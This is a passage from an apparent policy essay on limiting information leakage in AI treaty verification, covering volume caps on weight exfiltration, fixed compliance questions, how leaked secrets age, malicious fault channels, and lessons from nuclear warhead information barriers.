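A verifier who could ask anything would have almost 700 bits left over. No single limit on the total can solve this, so each kind of secret needs its own kind of limit. Protecting every one of the 20 research results would require a limit below one bit, and then the system couldn't release even one honest verdict. A limit that only just protected the weights would let every secret in the table leak many times over.

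### Cap the volume for bulk secrets

For weights, limiting the amount of information that gets out is enough, whatever that information is about. Negotiators can start from the smallest file that would still be useful to a rival, divide its size by a safety margin, and spread the result over the life of the agreement. With a 12.5-gigabyte file (10^11 bits), a margin of 1,000 and a ten-year agreement, the cap is 10^8 bits in total, or about 27,000 bits a day. The margin is a judgment that has to allow for better compression and for a rival who needs only part of a model.

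The cap has to cover every channel out of the place that holds the weights, including hidden ones. A cap of 27,000 bits a day is about a third of a bit per second. Cankaya's realistic target for ordinary servers is about a kilobit per second, some 3,000 times higher. He chose that target to address the risk of a prover smuggling out the results of forbidden work, so it shouldn't also be used as the limit for protecting weights.

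Each verdict should also cover a whole batch of workloads. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling. A separate verdict on each of a million workloads could release a million bits, about 37 times the daily cap.

The stricter rules for compact secrets should cover encryption keys and very small updates to a model that rivals already have, because a volume cap does not protect either.

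### Restrict what the verifier may ask

A compact secret could leak in full under any workable cap on the volume of information, so the limit has to apply to the questions the verifier asks. The verifier should ask only what it needs to check a rule of the agreement, and should phrase each question so that the answer depends as little as possible on the secret.

Nuclear researchers have worked out a way to measure that dependence. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, start from the ideal case, in which a verdict *Y* leaves the inspector's beliefs about a secret *X* unchanged:

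*p*(*X* | *Y*) = *p*(*X*)

This holds only if the verdict and the secret are statistically unrelated, which they rarely are. The researchers, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, therefore calculate how many bits the verdict reveals about the secret on average. That average depends on what the inspector believed beforehand, which the host can't know, so they use the highest value over all possible beliefs.

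In their simulated example, a genuine item contains cesium-137 and a second isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to hide which one. A detector counts gamma rays in one band of energies, and the system reports "valid" if the count falls within a range around the values for the two genuine items. With a range of about 3.75 standard deviations, the verdict can reveal nearly 0.8 bits of this one-bit secret. For instance, an inspector who had narrowed the possibilities to a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium could learn the isotope from the word "valid".

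With a range of less than one standard deviation, the verdict revealed very little about the isotope but still a reasonable amount about whether the item was genuine. A second design, with a separate range for each genuine item, leaked heavily at every setting. Reinhardt and colleagues caution that these results depend on the detector, the items and the possible fakes. The results still show that two yes/no tests of the same rule can leak very different amounts.

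They also suggest measuring a system's performance on objects that aren't sensitive. For AI, the parties could run a proposed screening program on open models whose settings are public and see how well the verdicts predict those settings. If a "compliant" verdict correlates with a particular architecture, the parties can rewrite the test before running it on a secret model.

Some rules can be checked while revealing almost nothing about how a model works. If developers may deploy only approved models, a machine can check whether a running model's hash is on a list of approved hashes. Cankaya points out that this check is unambiguous, whereas deciding whether to approve a new model takes judgment. Methods could leak during that decision, but it happens once per model instead of once per workload, so the parties can guard it much more carefully.

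### Fix the questions in advance

The parties also have to agree on wording and thresholds before the checks begin, because a verifier who can move a threshold can narrow down a number such as a compute total. Warhead inspections have the same requirement. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a method in which the parties must agree beforehand which parts of the signal to measure, for how long, and with which statistical tests.

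The answers to a fixed list of questions can still reveal too much. Ten questions, one for each binary digit of a number, identify one value out of 1,024 even if no question depends on an earlier answer. The prover therefore has to see the entire list before agreeing to it, and each question has to correspond to a rule.

Fixed questions conflict with another feature of Cankaya's design. He wants the verifier to be able to screen old records again with newer software, so that a cheater can't know which tricks will eventually be detected. But each new program could answer a new question about an old secret. One compromise would be to let new software improve how the system answers an existing question, while keeping the question and the permitted answers the same. Both sides would still have to examine the software, because a program presented as answering the existing question could answer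 a different one.

### Prefer questions with an expected answer

A verdict that everyone is 99% sure will be "compliant" reveals an average of 0.08 bits, but a "compliant" verdict reveals only about 0.014 bits, while a "not compliant" verdict reveals 6.6. A thousand independent verdicts of this kind would reveal about 81 bits on average, with about 66 coming from the ten or so unfavorable ones.

An average doesn't limit what a device controlled by a rival can leak, so the agreement should also cap the number of rare answers. If a system may report at most ten failures among 1,000 checks, the pattern of failures can carry about 78 bits, compared with just under ten bits if it may report at most one. Above the cap, the system would report only that there were too many failures, and an investigation would begin.

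The test's answer has to be predictable because the prover is likely to comply, not because the test would miss a violation. A test that always reports "compliant" leaks nothing, but it can't detect violations. After years of joint work with the United Kingdom on warhead monitoring, the U.S. Department of Energy (2017) concluded that an effective system depends on balancing the need to protect information against the need to provide enough of it.

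Rare answers also hurt innocent parties most, because a false alarm can show rivals that a developer uses an unusual but permitted method. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a procedure that discloses more information at each step and reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The first steps could take place inside the evaluation environment, so that the parties resolve most false alarms before anyone outside learns of them.

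### How leaks add up

The bits leaked through separate questions can total the sum of the questions' individual limits, but the harm depends on how a rival uses them. Suppose a rival would separately tune four training settings, each with 16 candidates as in the earlier example, and the agreement allows four leaked bits in total.

| Rival | All four bits on one setting | One bit on each of four settings |
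|---|---|---|
| Can test every candidate at $1 million a trial | $7.5 million | $16 million |
| Can make only one attempt per setting | $15 million | $4 million |

A rival who can test guesses gains most by collecting the first bit about many secrets, while one who can't gains most by completing a single secret. A limit shared among several secrets should therefore assume that the leaked bits are split in the way that most helps the rival in question.

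Leaks also add up across verifiers. If five governments each set a different fixed compute threshold, they could pool their verdicts and narrow down a model's total compute as closely as one government with a moving threshold. Treaty partners, regulators and outside evaluators may each hold part of the same secret, so a limit for each verifier is not enough. Somebody also has to keep a running total for each secret. The prover is the obvious candidate, since in Cankaya's design it receives a copy of everything that goes out. But the prover could use the running total as an excuse to refuse inspections, so the agreement has to state in advance which checks take priority when the limit is nearly reached.

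Related secrets also need a shared limit. A rival who learns a model's total training compute from one source and its size from another can work out the number of training tokens, even though nobody released it.

### How secrets age

Most leaks do less harm the later they happen, because a rival would eventually have found out the same thing itself. If a developer is 12 months ahead with a method, a leak on the first day can save a rival up to 12 months, but a leak nine months later can save it at most three. Delaying a verdict is therefore one of the simplest ways to protect a compact secret, as long as the rule doesn't require inspectors to stop a violation in progress.

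Ageing also limits how far small leaks accumulate. Suppose one bit leaks every month and each bit's value halves every six months. After ten years, 120 bits have leaked, but together they are worth only as much as about nine fresh ones. The general formula for the upper limit is

*b* / (1 − 2^(−1/*h*))

where *b* is the number of bits leaked each month and *h* is the number of months in which their value halves. The formula assumes that the harm is proportional to the number of bits. It also leaves out what a rival has already done with the information, since a rival who used a leaked method to catch up doesn't fall behind again when the method becomes public.

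There seem to be no measurements of how fast AI secrets lose value. The closest evidence is a passing remark about nuclear inspections in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper by Norway and the United Kingdom on their joint research into warhead dismantlement. The paper observes that operational details about a military nuclear complex are valid only for a time, and concludes that inspectors may need regular updates. Ageing thus protects the prover but also makes old information less useful to the verifier.

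Different secrets need protection for different lengths of time. Launching a new kind of model ends its secrecy but does not reveal the failures during its development, and a key to stolen encrypted weights stays dangerous for as long as the model is worth having.

### A device that fails on purpose

A device can also leak information by producing no output. Cankaya's evaluation environment releases a verdict only if all the computers produce the same result. If someone has programmed the verifier's computer to give a wrong result whenever the developer uses a certain method, the results won't match, and the verifier learns from the missing verdict that the developer used that method.

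Cankaya counts one leaked bit for each such fault and proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before becoming suspicious, but doesn't suggest a number. One bit per fault is right if the verifier learns only whether a particular check failed. But a device that can choose which of 1,000 checks to spoil can send almost ten bits with a single fault, because the position of the fault is part of the message.

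Honest equipment fails too. If it does so once in 1,000 checks on average, and the system makes 1,000 checks a month, the parties face this choice:

| Faults tolerated per month | Most that the pattern of faults can reveal | Honest equipment exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | In most months |
| 2 | 19 bits | About once a year |
| 5 | 43 bits | About once in 140 years |

Tolerating five faults would nearly eliminate false alarms, but it would also let a malicious device send enough data each month to reveal the six main training settings, which take about 28 bits. Better equipment would let the parties tolerate fewer faults without causing more false alarms.

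They can also hide the pattern by having the system repeat failed checks inside the environment and report only the month's number of faults. If that number ranges from zero to five, the report carries less than 2.6 bits. The verifier still needs proof that every failed check eventually produced a result. Otherwise, a cheating prover could deliberately cause faults to hide violations, and Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens when a cheater can pass anomalies off as malfunctions.

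### What nuclear inspectors could see

Nuclear weapons experts have worked on the same tradeoff for more than half a century. In a 1967 American test called FT-34, US inspectors examined 40 real nuclear weapons and 32 fakes as if they were checking a foreign power's disarmament. With the least access, the inspection exposed 34 items of classified information, and the inspectors correctly judged whether a weapon was real 48% of the time. With the most access, which included X-ray images, it exposed 112 items, and the inspectors were still right only about 80% of the time. The hosts hadn't tried to hide anything, so careful preparation could have reduced the exposure.

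Later systems put a machine between the weapon and the inspector. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays whose energies show which isotopes are present and in what proportions, and a state may regard the exact proportions in its warheads as secret. An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that analyzes these measurements out of the inspector's sight and displays only "yes" or "no". In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser describe two ways to turn the measurement into that answer.

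One way to limit leakage is to test agreed attributes. A system built by Russian scientists with American support checked whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than two kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. Three yes/no answers reveal at most three bits, and the inspectors never see the actual mass or ratio.

The other is to compare a weapon with a template, a recorded "fingerprint" of a reference weapon. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) note in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that TRIS, the best-known system of this kind, uses only 16 numbers. At 16 bits each, these would take up 256 bits, so nuclear secrets can be as compact as a training configuration. Checking an AI model against an approved list is similar to using a template, and it shares what Yan and Glaser see as the main difficulty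 with templates, making sure that the reference item is genuine.

Trials have shown that information barriers can work under controlled conditions. In August 2000, American experts at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation a system that confirmed six attributes of plutonium on a yes/no display. The Russian-built system was tested at Sarov in June 2009 on several kilograms of plutonium. In tests at Pantex, an American weapons plant, TRIS reliably identified various types of weapons and components.

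Norway and the United Kingdom jointly built a barrier that checks only the plutonium ratio. They tested it on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014, but still described it as a research tool that would be hard to use in real inspections. An exercise they held in 2010 also showed that too much secrecy can weaken an inspection. The host withheld building plans and details of the containers, and the inspectors left without knowing whether the host could fake the measurements.

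No trial has settled whom to trust with the equipment. The host fears a hidden channel that leaks its secrets, and the inspector fears a hidden switch that makes a fake look genuine. Yan and Glaser call these concerns serious obstacles to adopting such systems. They also found no consensus on exact thresholds, even for basic attributes such as the presence of plutonium.

One response is to avoid electronics that nobody can fully inspect. The 2026 system in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* uses only analog circuits and no software. It distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted uranium fake with high confidence, and it cleared genuine items.

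Another response is never to record the secret. In the approach Yan and Glaser describe, the host preloads the detectors with the negative of the warhead's neutron image. If the warhead is genuine, the image and its negative cancel out, and the inspector sees a blank. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) points out that sensitive information nobody has measured needs no protection afterward.

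### Where the comparison breaks down

Many warhead designs can pass the same plutonium test, so a pass reveals little about a particular warhead's design. Some AI rules, such as a ban on neuralese, concern the design itself, so the result of a compliance test would reveal part of the design even if the information barrier worked perfectly. Nuclear experience is therefore a better guide for compute thresholds and approved lists than for bans on research methods.

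A stolen warhead measurement is also harder to exploit than a leaked AI method, because the thief would still need plutonium and the means to build a weapon. AI methods change much faster, so a list of questions negotiated over several years could be out of date before the first inspection.

The servers in an AI inspection may handle millions of unrelated tasks, whereas warhead inspectors examine one object at a time. Harack and colleagues assume that future treaties might have to cover even sensitive military and intelligence uses of AI. An inspection checking a training rule could then expose state secrets that have nothing to do with AI development, and these need their own leakage limits.

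Even the nuclear precedent is incomplete. According to Reinhardt and colleagues, inspectors under START and New START used radiation detectors to confirm that objects were not nuclear, but did not measure actual warheads. Information barriers have long been used in laboratories and demonstrations, but not to enforce those treaties.

Norway and the United Kingdom recommend asking why each piece of information is classified instead of relying on broad labels, because a host can sometimes disclose the information safely. For example, if inspectors have to learn how a building is guarded, the host can change the arrangements afterwards. A developer can't replace a leaked research result in the same way.

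### When developers exaggerate the harm

A developer who wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to claim that every leak would be ruinous. The debate over US state bills on AI transparency shows how hard such claims can be to challenge. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examines bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois as they stood in September 2025. The bills would have required developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks but allowed them to redact trade secrets. The final texts may differ.

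The drafts let developers redact whatever they considered necessary and included no procedure for contesting a redaction. Hattingh argues that almost anything can qualify as a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and its secrecy has commercial value. That includes research ideas, compute, and knowledge of what doesn't work. Courts often don't decide whether something qualifies until there is a dispute, so companies have an incentive to redact first. He cites earlier secrecy claims about fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and workplace diversity data.

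His list overlaps heavily with the secrets that small leaks damage most. One bit about a failed experiment can save a rival millions, even though a failed experiment may sound like a weak excuse for secrecy. A skeptical regulator could therefore make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true claim.

A checker can use the five steps for estimating harm to test a developer's claims about how valuable a secret is. The checker can ask whether anyone has published the same information, what a rival would have to spend to find it, and whether the rival could test a guess. A claim that a model's width was worth millions would have failed in 2024, when outsiders could measure it for less than $1,000. Claims about unpublished research results are much harder to test, because the checker has to see the result and understand the field well enough to judge it.

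Hattingh proposes that developers submit their redactions and reasons to the state attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side. The company could suggest another way to disclose what the public needs. An independent administrative body could take the attorney general's place. The Illinois and Michigan drafts relied partly on outside auditors, but Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle ambiguous claims. He also wants an exception to secrecy for information the public needs to understand catastrophic risks.

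A rival state would not accept any of these officials. Between governments, a technical panel with members from both sides and a third country could do the job, working inside the prover's facility under the same restrictions as other inspectors. The panel would be a source of leaks, since its members would learn which secrets the developer valued most. It should therefore publish only whether it accepts a claim, not the estimate behind it.

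An agreement can also give developers less reason to exaggerate their need for secrecy. A successful claim of secrecy can move a check into a sealed environment, with one verdict for the whole batch, rather than exempt the developer from it, which would reward exaggeration. The developer still has to pass the check, so a false claim leaves the verifier with less detail but doesn't let a violation go unexamined.

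Promises of secrecy can be hard to take back. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, as Hattingh recounts, the US Supreme Court held that the government could not freely publish pesticide data that a company had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but could publish data submitted later without one. If American negotiators guarantee very strict leakage limits today, loosening them may therefore be difficult or expensive, even if the claimed harm turns out to be small.

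### Limits by secret

The secrets below are listed roughly from most to least harm per leaked bit, a judgment based on separate evidence for each secret. Keys and small updates are listed last because their rank depends on which files a rival already has.

| Secret | Bits to the useful content | Who can use it | Shape of the damage curve | Kind of limit | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
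| Whether a research approach works | One to a few per approach | Developers and states able to try it | Steep from the first bit; proportional for a list of results | Ask only if a rule requires it; combine rules; delay the answer | Moderate: good case histories, but no measured effect of a leak |
| Unusual settings and the formulas behind them | About 4 for a setting, 50 for a formula | Developers with similar models | Front-loaded | Fixed questions; hide ordinary settings too | Good for small models, weak at frontier scale |
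| Data mixture and source list | 24 for the mixture, 58 for seven dataset names | Developers with access to similar data | Mostly front-loaded | One verdict per batch; no reports on single documents | Mixed: small experiments conflict |
| Compute total | Fewer than 6 | Competitors planning their own runs; rival states | Front-loaded | Fixed thresholds shared by all verifiers; delay where possible | Good on size, weak on harm |
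| Ordinary architecture and settings | About 150 | Few, since similar designs are public | Front-loaded but low | Fixed questions; low priority | Good: many published designs |
| Selected training examples | 7,300 to name 1,000 from a known pool; 160 million for the text | Developers with a strong base model | Probably front-loaded | No transcripts leave; volume cap | Weak: few comparable experiments |
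| Base weights | 10^11 to 1.6 × 10^13 for a trillion weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Flat at first, then most of the value within a few percent of the file | Volume cap on all channels | Strong that small leaks are harmless; weak on the smallest useful file |
| Encryption keys and very small updates | 256 for a key, about 200 for the smallest update | Only those who have the matching file | Flat, then sudden for a key; front-loaded for an update | No questions about them; separate keys for inspections | Strong for keys; weak for updates to frontier models |
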